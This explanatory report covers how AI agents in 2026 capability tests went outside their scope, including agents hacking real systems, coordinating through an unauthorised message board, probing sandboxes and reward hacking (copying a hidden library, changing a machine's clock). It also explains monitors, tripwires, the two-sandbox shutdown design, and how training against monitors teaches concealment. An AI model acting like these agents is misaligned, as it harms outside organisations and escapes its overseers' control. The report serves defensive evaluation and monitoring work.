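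Anthropic later studied how a working way to quit might have changed the internal research model's behavior. Researchers replayed the model's run from selected points, adding an instruction that it could end the task without penalty if the environment had failed and it gave a valid reason. From the point where its target went down, the model quit within four turns every time. From a later point, when it had already put effort into a different route and had been considering whether the internet was real, it quit within ten turns only 40% of the time.

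Letting an agent quit easily could make its ability score too low, because it might abandon a hard task it could have solved. Requiring the agent to give a reason for quitting helps. For example, if it reports that its target is down, the harness can check, and send it back to work if the target is running.

### Instructions and claims

None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. Irregular says that the instructions in the scenario with the real company's name included the target's name and internal addresses. Both accounts can be true, since a prompt can name a target without forbidding attacks on anything else. AISI's prompt had no rules for using the internet, and AISI explains that such rules had not clearly seemed necessary for models with alignment training.

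Anthropic now wants every prompt to state the permitted targets, actions and network boundaries, and to phrase the boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The wording matters mainly if someone has left the network open. The claim of no access would then be false, but an agent that had been told not to access the internet would still know to leave a working connection alone.

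A false claim in the prompt is worse than no claim, because it gives the agent a reason to misread what it finds. An agent told that it has no internet access may conclude that any website that responds is part of the exercise and that it is meant to attack it. Claude models repeatedly described real systems as simulated, although Anthropic no longer accepts that the prompt fully explains this behavior.

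Telling the agent that a machine is offline can still be useful, because it saves the agent from wasting time on downloads. Testers can say so once they have checked, as long as they also give an instruction that still applies if the machine turns out to be online.

Replays of the Opus 4.7 incident show how much permission mattered. Anthropic's researchers restarted the model from the point where it had found the real company's website, changed part of what it saw, and measured how often it went on to interact with the site.

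| Change to the transcript | Replays in which the model interacted with the real site |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| A registration record showing an established business | 67% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 23% |
| A message to the model forbidding access | 0% |

Giving Opus 4.7 more evidence that the company was real made almost no difference, because the model had already recognised that it was. Telling the model that it lacked permission made a large difference, and most of the remaining activity was only reading. Opus 4.7 seems to have needed to be told what it was allowed to attack far more than where it was.

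The results for Mythos 5 are less encouraging. Researchers inserted a reminder to stay within scope shortly before points where the model had taken harmful actions. It stopped immediately in 90% of replays when the reminder was the last thing it had read, in 55% when there was one turn in between, and in 40% when there were three. The original run had more than 1,800 actions, so an instruction given at the start could have been far back by the time it mattered.

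The replays began when the model was already moving toward misbehaviour, so they don't show whether a clear limit at the start would have prevented it. They do suggest repeating the limit throughout the run. In an ability test, a harness can add a short statement of scope to every turn with little downside, but in a conduct test, constant reminders would make the situation less like ordinary use and could hide the behaviour that testers want to measure.

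### Why a prompt can't replace a barrier

After its July incident, OpenAI built a test of how often models attack infrastructure outside the scope of ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate could be more than 100 times lower with OpenAI's production harness and system prompt (the standing instructions a developer gives a model before any task) than with the short, generic prompts it normally gives research models. The production prompt for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, encourages the model to stay within bounds and prevent harmful actions.

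This is a very large effect for a change that requires no new isolation. But OpenAI changed the harness and the prompt together, so the result doesn't show how much the prompt alone contributed. It also doesn't include the underlying rates, which determine how likely an attack remains. If the model attacked infrastructure in 10% of runs before the change and 0.1% afterwards, an evaluation of 1,000 runs would still have a 63% chance of at least one attack.

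Models also cross limits that testers have clearly stated. Anthropic built simulated capture-the-flag tasks that could only be solved by going outside the stated scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as deceiving a person or breaking into somebody else's system, in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 did so in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. Another model simulated the environment and tried to bring out bad behaviour, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would produce. They are still far too high for testers to rely on the prompt alone to keep a model within its limits.

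A more basic problem with using a prompt as containment is that it works only if the model follows it, and before a test nobody knows how reliably a new model will do that under pressure. A blocked network connection doesn't depend on the model's cooperation. Anthropic admits that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. A test that relied only on the prompt would also depend on one layer, and a less dependable one.

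### Where the behaviour may come from

Anthropic's experiment with 80 environments that rewarded cheating offers one explanation for why some models go so far to finish a task. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) describe training a large Claude model on real training environments that Anthropic knew to be open to reward hacking. Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers didn't intend. Some of the environments had already produced cheating in an earlier training run, and reviewers had found the weakness in others. The researchers named the resulting model Hacker-Opus.

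In a simulation based on the AISI incident, Hacker-Opus was told that it had access to the real internet and that no target outside the test was in scope. It attacked outside systems even after describing them as real. In another simulation, it read notes from an earlier agent that had considered attacking Hugging Face and stopped for ethical reasons. Hacker-Opus went ahead with the attack to get the answer key. The model as it was before this training never carried out an unauthorised attack in the simulations.

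Hacker-Opus appeared well behaved when there was no clear grader, or when misbehaving could not raise its reward. Qi and colleagues found no evidence that it was trying to preserve itself or sabotage research. It seems to have learned to pursue a high score on its current task by almost any means. This would make the problem hard to detect with ordinary conduct tests. It would be more likely to appear in a capability test, which has both a hard task and a score.

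OpenAI also recorded a training task in which an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent took control of its machine, changed the time and received the reward. OpenAI found that this kind of probing became more common during one of the training runs behind the model that led the July attack. Anthropic froze changes to its training environments for about a month in April and flagged more than 10% of those in use for problems such as cheating, broken tasks and configuration errors.

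The experiment shows only that heavy exposure to such environments can produce this behaviour, not that it did so in the real incidents. The researchers chose the 80 environments for their flaws, and the attacks took place only in simulation. Qi and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. Anthropic also looked for the source of one fault in Mythos 5, its habit of reasoning its way around evidence and rules, and found no single cause. Mild forms appeared in training but didn't become more common as it went on.

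Anthropic has better evidence about what reduces the habit. It built some deliberately impossible training tasks and rewarded the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle. It left these out when training the final version of Mythos 5, partly because it worried they made the model lazy. It now considers leaving them out a mistake. In a later comparison, graders scored models' reasoning from 1 to 10, with 10 the most biased. The released Mythos 5 averaged about 4.1, while a version trained with a wider range of alignment tasks averaged about 2.8. An impossible task can therefore teach a model to stop or to cheat, depending on which its developers reward.

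## Triggers and monitors that flag dangerous behaviour

Clear instructions and better training make a model less likely to overstep its bounds, but they don't alert anyone when it does. Testers use tripwires and monitors for that. Monitors are rules or second models that read an agent's actions and flag problems. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) cautions that many monitoring techniques are new and that researchers don't yet understand their limits well.

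### What a detector can watch

Detectors differ mainly in what they read, which also determines how early they can give a warning.

| What it watches | Typical signal | Earliest warning | What it tends to miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network traffic | A connection to an address outside the test | As the data leaves | Misuse of a permitted service | Working out what normal traffic looks like |
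| The host machine | A program gains rights it should not have | As the change happens | Misuse of valid permissions | Sensors on every machine |
| Tool calls | A command aimed at a system out of scope | Before the command runs | Harm that no single command reveals | A check on every action |
| Written reasoning | A stated plan to leave the test | Often several steps before the action | Plans that the model doesn't write down | A second model that reads long texts |
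| Internal activity | A pattern linked to deception, for example | While the model produces its next output | Patterns that nobody has trained the detector to find | Access to the inside of the model |
| Decoys | Any contact at all | At the moment of contact | Agents that never touch one | Building the decoys and keeping them out of proper runs |

Network monitors work best when a test should have no outside traffic. In a sealed run, one connection to an outside address is enough reason to stop the test. On the open internet, an agent may legitimately contact hundreds of sites, and the monitor has to pick out the few that matter. AISI's security team caught its July agents through their use of Tor, but only on the fourth day. OpenAI now combines intrusion detection with alarms for data leaving the network and for unusual volumes of traffic. Traffic to an approved server is still hard to judge,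 and OpenAI's agents exchanged their messages through a package server they had permission to use.

Sensors on the host machine can detect an agent that takes control of its virtual machine, as two of OpenAI's agents did on 9 July. They would have helped less in May, when agents started their message board without exploiting any flaw, because there was no break-in to detect.

A monitor that reads tool calls during a hacking test needs a list of permitted targets, because without one it can't distinguish an attack on a target from the same attack on a system outside the test. Anthropic therefore asks testers to give the monitor the scope of the exercise. OpenAI says the filters in its products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe, but the assigned task was itself to exploit software flaws, so a flag would not by itself show that an agent had gone outside the test.

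OpenAI's coding agent also has an "auto-review" mode, in which another model checks any tool call that needs elevated permissions, then either blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. When OpenAI ran this reviewer on recorded runs from the July incident, the reviewer flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. These experiments were preliminary, and the reviewer doesn't check calls that don't need elevated permissions.

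Written reasoning often gives an earlier warning than actions do, because many models write out a plan before they carry it out. OpenAI found that its models were "highly explicit" in their reasoning about attempts to deceive automated graders. Turchin had hoped for a similar warning in the more dangerous case of a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to act against its operators. In Turchin's model of confinement, the turn might appear briefly as a plain, unencrypted "thought", and one of the main purposes of the box is to detect it.

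A model's reasoning can also mislead a monitor when the model is mistaken. Claude models repeatedly described real systems as simulated while attacking them. A monitor that accepted this description would have let the attack continue, but one that also checked the network address could have raised an alarm. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) points out that monitors can read an agent's actions, its reasoning or both. Reading both seems clearly better, because the actions can reveal an attack that the reasoning misdescribes.

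These detectors help only where they are installed. OpenAI had monitored reasoning for some time, but mostly when its own staff used coding agents, not in research tests. Anthropic also monitored its internal coding agents and watched some high-risk evaluations live, but it says its security work missed "evaluations—and third-party evaluations above all".

monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, want independent evaluators to work inside a developer and check such claims one at a time. Their list includes coverage (monitors run everywhere that the company uses its models), capability (a monitor would detect a rogue agent) and trust (the monitor is itself trustworthy). Trust matters because developers often build monitors from their own internal models. If the monitor is a close relative of the agent it watches, the two may make the same mistake,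 much as two firewalls with one settings file can fail together.

### Blocking, alerting and reviewing

A monitor can act before a command runs, while it runs, or after it ends. Only a monitor that acts before the command runs can prevent irreversible effects.

After its incidents, Anthropic built a classifier (a model that sorts actions into categories) to detect when an agent aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape from it or unexpectedly gets internet access. When the classifier flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human. Anthropic restarted its internal cyber evaluations with this system in place.

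Ending the task matters as much as blocking the call. Suppose a classifier catches 95% of escape attempts. If the first catch ends the run, an agent's first attempt has a 5% chance of getting through, and usually there is no second. If the classifier only blocks the call and the agent may try 20 times, the chance that at least one attempt gets through is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> ≈ 0.64,

or 64%, if the attempts are independent. Something like this happened at OpenAI on 9 July, when an agent that the outbound limits had blocked went on to get out through the package server.

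At two seconds each, checks on every command add only about 17 minutes to a run of 500 commands. False alarms are a bigger problem, because a blocking monitor that raises one ends a useful run before anyone has looked at it.

If a monitor only raises an alarm, the agent can keep acting while someone decides what to do. AISI made real-time monitoring a condition for resuming its highest-risk evaluations. Anthropic asks its testing partners to monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network activity continuously. It also asks that the monitor alert a person and end the run if the run goes outside its scope.

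Reviewing logs after a run can't prevent harm in that run, but it can find a fault that would otherwise affect later ones. A review of this kind found Anthropic's incidents. The work grows quickly as runs get longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) describes transcripts of hundreds of pages, and one evaluation of AI research skills that produced almost 13 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. At about three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 650 hours to read that output.

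Testers therefore ask language models to read the logs, but two people who phrase the question differently may get different answers from the same transcript. Pilditch and colleagues built a tool that defines the behaviour labels in advance, places each label on a timeline of the run and links it to the passage it came from, so that a reviewer can check it. In the 13-million-token evaluation, the tool showed that the agents spent most of their effort on operational work and writing up. There was little sign of a sustained stage of forming hypotheses. A live monitor that looks only for escapes would not have detected this pattern, and a reader of the final paper might not have guessed it.

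### Tripwires and the two-sandbox design

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes tripwires, which test a confined system for signs of danger, possibly without its knowledge, and shut it down if they find any. One of his examples is a network port that appears to lead to the internet but actually triggers a shutdown. A system that never tries to get out will never touch the port, so contact with it is strong evidence of an escape attempt.

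OpenAI is now adding "deception-based tripwires" to its research environment. One such tripwire might be a decoy password for a server that no task requires. In a hacking exercise, agents are supposed to collect every password they find in the cyber range, so a decoy inside the range would also flag agents that are behaving properly. The decoy has to be outside the range, where an agent that follows its instructions has no reason to look.

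Testers also get some tripwires without having to build them. A proper run has no reason to request an outside address through a package server, so every refused request of that kind is a warning. Three such requests failed at OpenAI around 13:00 on 6 July, shortly after the company rebuilt its server. The first successful one came 35 hours later. OpenAI's timeline includes no response to the failures. A rule that stopped a run at the first refused request would have been simple, since it needs no second model and no judgment about the agent's motives.

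In *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI*, Conitzer notes that people setting tripwires may not know what to look for, especially if the system wants to avoid detection. Better engineering doesn't remove this weakness. Conitzer proposes making the system want to set off the tripwire.

The design has two sandboxes, one inside the other. The AI starts in the inner one and talks to people through a restricted channel, such as text messages. Designers make the inner sandbox just strong enough that an escape from it would worry them. They put a simple, fast and reliable shutdown button between the inner and outer walls, and make the outer sandbox as strong as they can. The AI's main goal is to press the button, and its secondary goal is to do the work people give it.

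A system capable enough to be dangerous can reach the button that switches it off, and presses it, while a weaker system can't reach the button, so its best option is to be useful. Conitzer compares this to a safety valve that opens when the pressure reaches a set level.

The designers have to make sure that any dangerous ability would also let the system open the inner sandbox. If they worry about unrestricted web access, they can set up a public website that shuts the system down as soon as the system visits it. If they worry about manipulation, they can add puzzles about what other people believe and want, which should be easier than manipulating the operator. They can't provide such an exit for an ability that nobody thought of.

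Conitzer sets out the conditions under which the design would work. He describes an AI's abilities as a list of scores, written as a vector. For every dangerous vector *c*, there must be a lower vector *a* for which four things hold:

- Any system at level *a* or above can get out of the inner sandbox.
- People try out a system with abilities *b*, where *a* < *b* < *c*, and finish evaluating it before they try a stronger one.
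- That system immediately leaves the inner sandbox and presses the button.
- People then stop building stronger systems.

If all four assumptions hold, nobody creates a system at level *c*, because an earlier one has shut itself down and ended the project. The proof is one sentence long, and Conitzer offers it mainly to show how much one has to assume. Developers who see a system shut itself down may be tempted to strengthen the inner sandbox and restart it, which would make the failsafe pointless.

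Current models seem furthest from meeting the condition about pressing the button. It requires a system whose strongest goal is its own shutdown, and which pursues that goal quickly and without side effects. The system mustn't make other changes in the world to ensure that the shutdown succeeds, or build further systems to check that it did. Nobody can directly give a language model a goal like this. A prompt such as "your top objective is to shut down" competes with everything the model learned in training, and Conitzer points out that a model trained to complete all its objectives might postpone the shutdown until it had finished the other work. The agents of 2026 went to great lengths to finish tasks, so an agent like those could well keep working on its task without pressing the button.

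The design would also limit what a test can measure. A model that can escape the inner sandbox shuts down immediately, so the testers learn that it can escape but not what it could do next. Conitzer expects that a system that can't escape would spend a short while trying to before giving up and turning to its task.

Conitzer mentions a simpler version of the design that assumes nothing about the system's goals and shuts it down automatically when it gets through the inner wall. This is an ordinary tripwire with a second sandbox behind it, and testers could use it today with a model that does not have shutdown as a goal. The outer sandbox only has to hold until the run stops.

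### What OpenAI did with three alerts

OpenAI's monitoring worked at least three times in the summer of 2026. What differed was the response.

| Date | The alert | What responders found | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool reported a port sweep, a search for machines that accept a certain kind of connection | An ExploitGym run was using the package server as a message board and as a stepping stone to other machines | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
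| 5 July | Monitoring raised an alarm after the server had failed | Someone had administrator-level control of the server and had added an unauthorised user | Took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and rebuilt it; cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | The security tool reported unusual requests involving accounts and permissions | Agents had administrator control again; a day later, evidence linked them to Hugging Face | Stopped the ExploitGym runs, then blocked the evaluation altogether |

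The responders on 27 June traced the alert to the right evaluation and understood that agents were using the server in a way nobody had intended. They had two weeks before the first break-in at Hugging Face, and stopping the run would only have delayed an OpenAI test. But they apparently had no rule requiring them to stop it.

On 5 July the responders treated the problem as a compromised server, repaired it, and let the agents that had compromised it go back to work. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board at that point or see its significance, although responders had identified it eight days earlier. Around 26 May another internal team had noticed agents using a message board and getting internet access they should not have had, but no one person at the company had enough of the information to draw the right conclusion.

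The alert of 19 July finally led to a shutdown, six days after the activity at Hugging Face had ended. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff had reported that every workload involving that family of models was shut down. Six days later, OpenAI found another version of the model still running. A shutdown takes longer to complete when nobody has a full list of what is running.

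OpenAI has since made pausing the default. It aims for its reasoning monitors to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and the most severe alerts page somebody at any hour. OpenAI expects the teams to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alert is false. It is also building a system that ends an evaluation when the people it pages don't respond. Under this rule, the responders of 27 June would have had to stop the run, because they knew the alert was genuine. The rule covers reasoning monitors and that alert came from a network tool, but OpenAI is preparing similar triggers for other security signals, including attempts to get around a boundary and unauthorised contact between runs.

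If people are notified within 30 minutes and decide within another 30, an agent still has up to an hour to act. On 11 July, a Hugging Face server's credentials appeared on the message board only 26 minutes after the server first disclosed its secret settings to an agent. A rule about how quickly people must respond is too slow for an action like that, and only a monitor that blocks the action can help.

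OpenAI estimates that its current reasoning monitor would have paged the security team more than a day before its models broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, since the agents had discussed their plans openly for days. But the company made the estimate after studying the incident, and says hindsight had improved its ability to find this kind of behaviour. The estimate also does not cover how staff would have responded to the page. An earlier alert had already given them two weeks' warning, so an extra day would have helped only if somebody had used it to stop the agents.

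ASD recommends that organisations test their emergency shutdown procedures and make sure operators can isolate systems or stop a test. OpenAI could have used a drill to learn who had the authority to stop an evaluation and whether they could find all of its copies. A team could run such a drill in an afternoon without a dangerous model.

### How often an alarm is right

Whether it is practical to pause every doubtful run depends on how many false alarms the monitor raises. In tests where dangerous runs are rare, most alarms can be false even if the monitor is accurate.

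Anthropic's first review found 6 bad runs among 141,006. Suppose a monitor catches all six and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It raises about 1,410 false alarms, so only 6 of its 1,416 flags are correct. In general, if *b* is the share of bad runs, *d* the share of those that the monitor catches and *f* its false positive rate, the share of flags that are correct is

*db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

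| False positive rate | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 0.4% |
| 0.1% | 141 | 4% |
| 0.01% | 14 | 30% |
| 0.001% | 1.4 | 81% |

In AISI's July test, 10 of 122 runs went out of scope. At a 1% false positive rate, the same monitor would raise about one false alarm there, and 90% of its flags would be correct. Testers who give agents wide access to the internet can therefore trust an alarm more than testers with a sealed environment and well-behaved models can.

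When there are 235 false alarms for every true one, people stop believing the alarms. Anthropic saw something similar in its training. Automated monitors flagged flawed environments, but human reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed the flags as false positives. Anthropic is tightening the rules for when reviewers may dismiss a flag.

The calculation suggests that for short, cheap runs, it makes sense to stop every flagged run first and investigate a sample later. At a 1% false positive rate, stopping them automatically loses 1% of the useful runs, which testers can usually repeat. Having a person examine each flag before deciding takes far more time. At 20 minutes per flag, 1,416 flags take 472 hours, or about 12 working weeks, and the agents keep running in the meantime.

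The monitor is more likely to end a long run by mistake, because it has more chances to be wrong. If it wrongly flags one command in 10,000, it ends about 1% of harmless runs with 100 commands, 5% of those with 500 and 18% of those with 2,000. To end no more than 1% of harmless runs with 500 commands, it could wrongly flag no more than about one command in 50,000. False alarms are also most common in the runs that testers most want to see, because hard tasks take longer and an inventive attack on the permitted target may resemble an attempt to escape.

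Pausing a run instead of ending it would save much of this, if the harness can store the state of the machine and continue later. Pausing doesn't suit every test, though. The target in one of Anthropic's exercises shut down after 24 hours, so an agent that resumed too late could not have completed its task.

Running several checks in a row can also reduce false alarms. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), review by a model, investigation by an agent, further automated investigation and finally a human response. Suppose the first check wrongly flags 1% of Anthropic's harmless runs, and each of the next two wrongly confirms a tenth of the false alarms it receives. The first check would then raise 1,410 false alarms, of which about 14 would remain for a person to read.

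Requiring all three checks to flag a run raises the chance of missing a bad one. If each check recognises 95% of bad runs, and their mistakes are independent, all three will flag only 86%. A bad run goes unnoticed if any one check clears it, whereas an agent has to get past every wall to escape. Testers could avoid part of this loss by letting the clearest signals, such as contact with a decoy, trigger a shutdown on their own.

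These error rates are hard to measure. A monitor that catches six out of six bad runs could still have a true detection rate as low as 61%, at the 95% confidence level. To show with the same confidence that its false positive rate is below 0.01%, testers would need about 30,000 harmless runs without a false alarm. Real incidents are too rare to supply the bad runs, which may be why OpenAI also tests its monitors on simulated attacks.

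### Why training with a monitor can teach concealment

Penalising a model in training for bad behaviour that a monitor recognises can teach the model to evade the monitor. The model can avoid the penalty either by no longer misbehaving or by misbehaving in a form the monitor doesn't recognise, and training reinforces whichever it does.

Suppose a model takes shortcuts in 40 of every 100 tasks and mentions 30 of them in its written reasoning. Penalizing reasoning that mentions shortcuts might cut the mentions to 10 while the model still takes all 40 shortcuts. Anyone who watched only the reasoning would see mentions fall by two-thirds and conclude that the problem was mostly solved.

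Anthropic works hard to avoid training on a model's reasoning because it worries the model would learn to hide that reasoning. In the spring of 2026, the company found that several configuration errors had caused a fraction of its runs to train on reasoning anyway. A reward meant to encourage honesty had also led Mythos Preview, during training, to add excessive disclaimers without becoming more honest. Anthropic discarded three days of training because of this and other signs of reward hacking.

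The classifier that guards Anthropic's evaluations would create pressure to evade detection if the company used it unchanged in training. The model usually gets no reward when a flagged task is ended, so training would in effect punish it for being caught. Anthropic therefore built a modified version for its training environments, designed not to reward evasion. Some high-risk environments are still paused for manual review or until an updated classifier is ready.

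Penalising actions is less risky than penalising reasoning, because a harmful action usually leaves a trace whether or not the model mentions it. OpenAI plans to make wider use of reward models in training to discourage unsafe behaviour, which seems reasonable as long as it keeps some monitors out of training. A model gets no practice at evading a monitor that never affects its training. But a developer who discards each version the monitor flags and retrains until one passes is still selecting for versions the monitor can't catch.

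Reasoning may become less useful even without such mistakes. In AISI's tests of unreleased systems, Taylor and colleagues tracked the properties that make models possible to monitor. They report that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than they expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) connects this to the July incidents, since people need the same evidence to stop an agent and to work out afterwards what it did.

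Monitoring a model's internal activity could catch some of the dangerous behaviour that monitoring its written output misses, because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. OpenAI already uses activation probes as the first layer of its internal monitoring. But training a model not to trigger such a probe could also teach it to conceal dangerous behaviour in its internal activity.

For now, monitors that read a model's internal activity are mainly available to the companies that build the models. Most outside testers reach a model over a network and see only what it writes and does. To use such a monitor, they would need the developer to run it for them, even though the test is partly meant to check the developer's claims.

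## How restrictions change the measured level of ability

Restrictions that make a test safer also change the score. A system that lacks a tool, or runs out of memory or time, fails tasks it could solve with fewer restrictions. If the system can find the answers online, it passes tasks it couldn't solve on its own.

Suppose a developer decides in advance that a system is dangerous if it can solve a certain share of a set of hacking tasks. In a test of ability, a false negative occurs when a dangerous system scores below that threshold, and a false positive occurs when a harmless system scores above it. Let *a* be the share of tasks the system could solve in realistic conditions, and *r* the share of those solutions that the restrictions prevent. The system then honestly solves *v* = *a*(1 − *r*) of the tasks. If it finds leaked answers to a share *l* of the rest, its expected score is

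*v* + (1 − *v*)*l*.

Restrictions and leaked answers can make a weak system look more dangerous than a strong one. A dangerous system that could solve half the tasks scores 30% if the restrictions prevent 40% of its solutions and no answers leak. A weak system that could solve only a tenth of the tasks scores 46% if the restrictions prevent none of its solutions and it finds leaked answers to 40% of the others.

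The score alone isn't enough to determine *r* or *l*. A score of 30% therefore shows only that this system solved 30% of the tasks with the tools, time and computing power it was given. Under the weakest-link rule of Singh and colleagues, a claim that nobody could use the system for serious attacks also needs evidence that better tools or more time wouldn't raise the score much.

### Memory and time

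Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) compares one Claude model's performance on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, under six settings that differed only in computing resources. The strictest setting shut down a container as soon as it exceeded the benchmark's recommended memory or processing power.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Score compared with the strictest setting |
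|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount as a hard limit | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Tripling the limit mostly prevented errors in runs that would have failed anyway. When the limit was raised further, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agents must have been solving tasks that they couldn't solve before. On one task, which involves fitting a statistical model, some AI models start by installing a large set of data-science packages, and under a tight limit they run out of memory before writing any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need very little memory. The first group fails under a tight limit because of their habits, and would probably fail for the same reason on a sealed machine without those packages.

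The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Across 227 problems with ten attempts each, five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends giving each task a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher cut-off. It also recommends doubting any leaderboard lead of less than 3 points unless the settings match.

The maintainers of Terminal-Bench used Anthropic's method to recalibrate version 4.0 of the benchmark, which now allows eight hours for every task. The strongest models rarely or never run out of time, but Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on its full run, compared with 6.5 billion for Opus 5. The same time limit can therefore restrict one model much more than another.

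Faulty tasks also lower scores. Buchanan, Linderman and Re, in *Benchmarks as Software*, found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Repairing them raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but barely changed their order. Such faults therefore matter little when choosing between coding assistants, but they matter much more when a fixed score marks the danger threshold, because a fault that lowers every score can put every dangerous system below it.

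### Reasoning budgets

Testers usually cap the number of tokens an agent may use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) raised these caps for six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. Each model ran each task ten times. It could submit up to 999 answers, and when its working memory filled up, it could continue from a summary of its earlier work. The table shows the average gain compared with using the largest budget published tests typically use.

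| Benchmark | Subject | Usual budget, in tokens | Raised budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line tasks | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Software repair | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

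The small gains have different explanations. HealthBench hardly improved with more than 600 times the budget, so extra reasoning doesn't seem to help there. On SWE-Bench Pro, the budget less than doubled, and most of the benefit had come earlier. AISI's *More compute, more capability* starts from 1 million tokens instead and reports that increasing the budget to 10 million raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25%. The FrontierMath figure is less certain than the others because it is based on only 12 problems.

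McFadyen and colleagues also found that a single attempt understates what a model can do. Repeated submissions raised scores by 6.4 to 17.3 points, with the smallest gain on FrontierMath and the largest on Humanity's Last Exam. The gain on the latter was 9.3 points without feedback and 25.2 when the model learned whether each answer was right. A hacker can see whether an attack worked, so a hacking test that allows one attempt and gives no feedback is likely to produce false negatives. For other work, scoring repeated submissions this way may overstate ability, because it counts the best answer a model ever submitted, and on HealthBench models often replaced a good answer with a worse one.

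AISI measures how the token budget affects hacking tests using a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes with an 80% success rate. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated time horizon of the strongest models from roughly 2 hours to 14. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens. No model completed AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones", which takes an expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens.

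AISI kept the 2.5-million cap because without it, models solved so many of the tasks that nobody could calculate a time horizon. The cap makes models comparable, but it also makes their scores too low in absolute terms. It is therefore a reasonable choice for tracking progress but a poor one for deciding whether a model is safe to release.

Finding the top of the curve takes many tokens. AISI found that each doubling of the token budget adds about the same number of points. Going from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens takes 4.3 doublings. If each added 3 points (an invented figure), the score would rise by 13 points, and another 13 would take a billion tokens per attempt. Newer models also gain more from large budgets than older ones do, so tests with a fixed budget tend to underestimate the most capable models the most.

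### More room to reason, more chances to leave the test

In July 2026, OpenAI gave its agents large budgets on ExploitGym, some far larger than those in its products, to find out the most they could do. This was reasonable, since larger budgets reduce false negatives, but it also made the test more dangerous. Larger budgets made agents more likely to join the unauthorised message board, and OpenAI found that agents allowed to work longer were more likely to probe their sandboxes.

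Part of the increase comes from run length, since a longer run gives an agent more chances to go out of scope. Suppose the risk is 0.1% per million tokens. A run of 2.5 million tokens then has a risk of about 0.25%, and a run of 50 million about 4.9%. The real increase was probably steeper, because OpenAI's agents turned to forbidden methods more often as they went on. An agent tries the obvious approaches first, and after many hours it may have only the forbidden ones left.

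Testers could instead give the agent twenty short attempts, each from a clean machine. This should reduce the risk, but McFadyen and colleagues found that splitting a budget this way helps least on tasks where the agent builds up changes in one environment, as it does in a hacking test. It seems better to keep the long runs but stop increasing the budget once the score no longer rises. AISI is developing a way to find that point, which it calls the "minimum informative budget".

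### Why a fetched answer counts for nothing

A correct answer is evidence of ability only if a weak system would be less likely to give it. Suppose a capable system solves a task 80% of the time and a weak one 10% of the time. A success then raises the odds that the system is capable by a factor of eight. If both can download the solution, both succeed every time, so a success leaves the odds unchanged and the score for that task is invalid.

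OpenAI's agents were looking online for solutions to ExploitGym. If an agent had submitted a stolen solution, the result would not have measured its ability to exploit software flaws. Cutting off internet access would therefore have protected the measurement as well as Hugging Face. Although nobody had designed it as a test, the break-in was still strong evidence of hacking ability.

OpenAI found that the same problem can occur without internet access. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library that it was allowed to query but not read. It got access to the hidden library, copied it, and received a reward for the perfect match.

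Pang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Glasseek*, measured the effect of leaks on BrowseComp, which tests how well agents find obscure facts on the web. They searched the records of five agents for attempts to reach benchmark material, and a second model checked whether the pages matched the question. They then blocked Hugging Face's dataset pages, code repositories and any address containing a benchmark's name, and restricted access to local files.

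| Agent | Runs with a leak | Accuracy on those questions, before and after blocking | Overall score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents-A1 | 11.2% | 91.6% → 46.5% | 63.4% → 58.3% |
| XYZ-Aquila-mini | 9.3% | 89.1% → 62.2% | 68.6% → 65.9% |
| BigBang-V1 | 4.8% | 86.9% → 75.4% | 70.2% → 69.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 2.1% | 77.8% → 51.9% | 71.3% → 70.8% |
| Apodex-mini | 3.3% | 81.0% → 76.2% | 64.2% → 64.1% |

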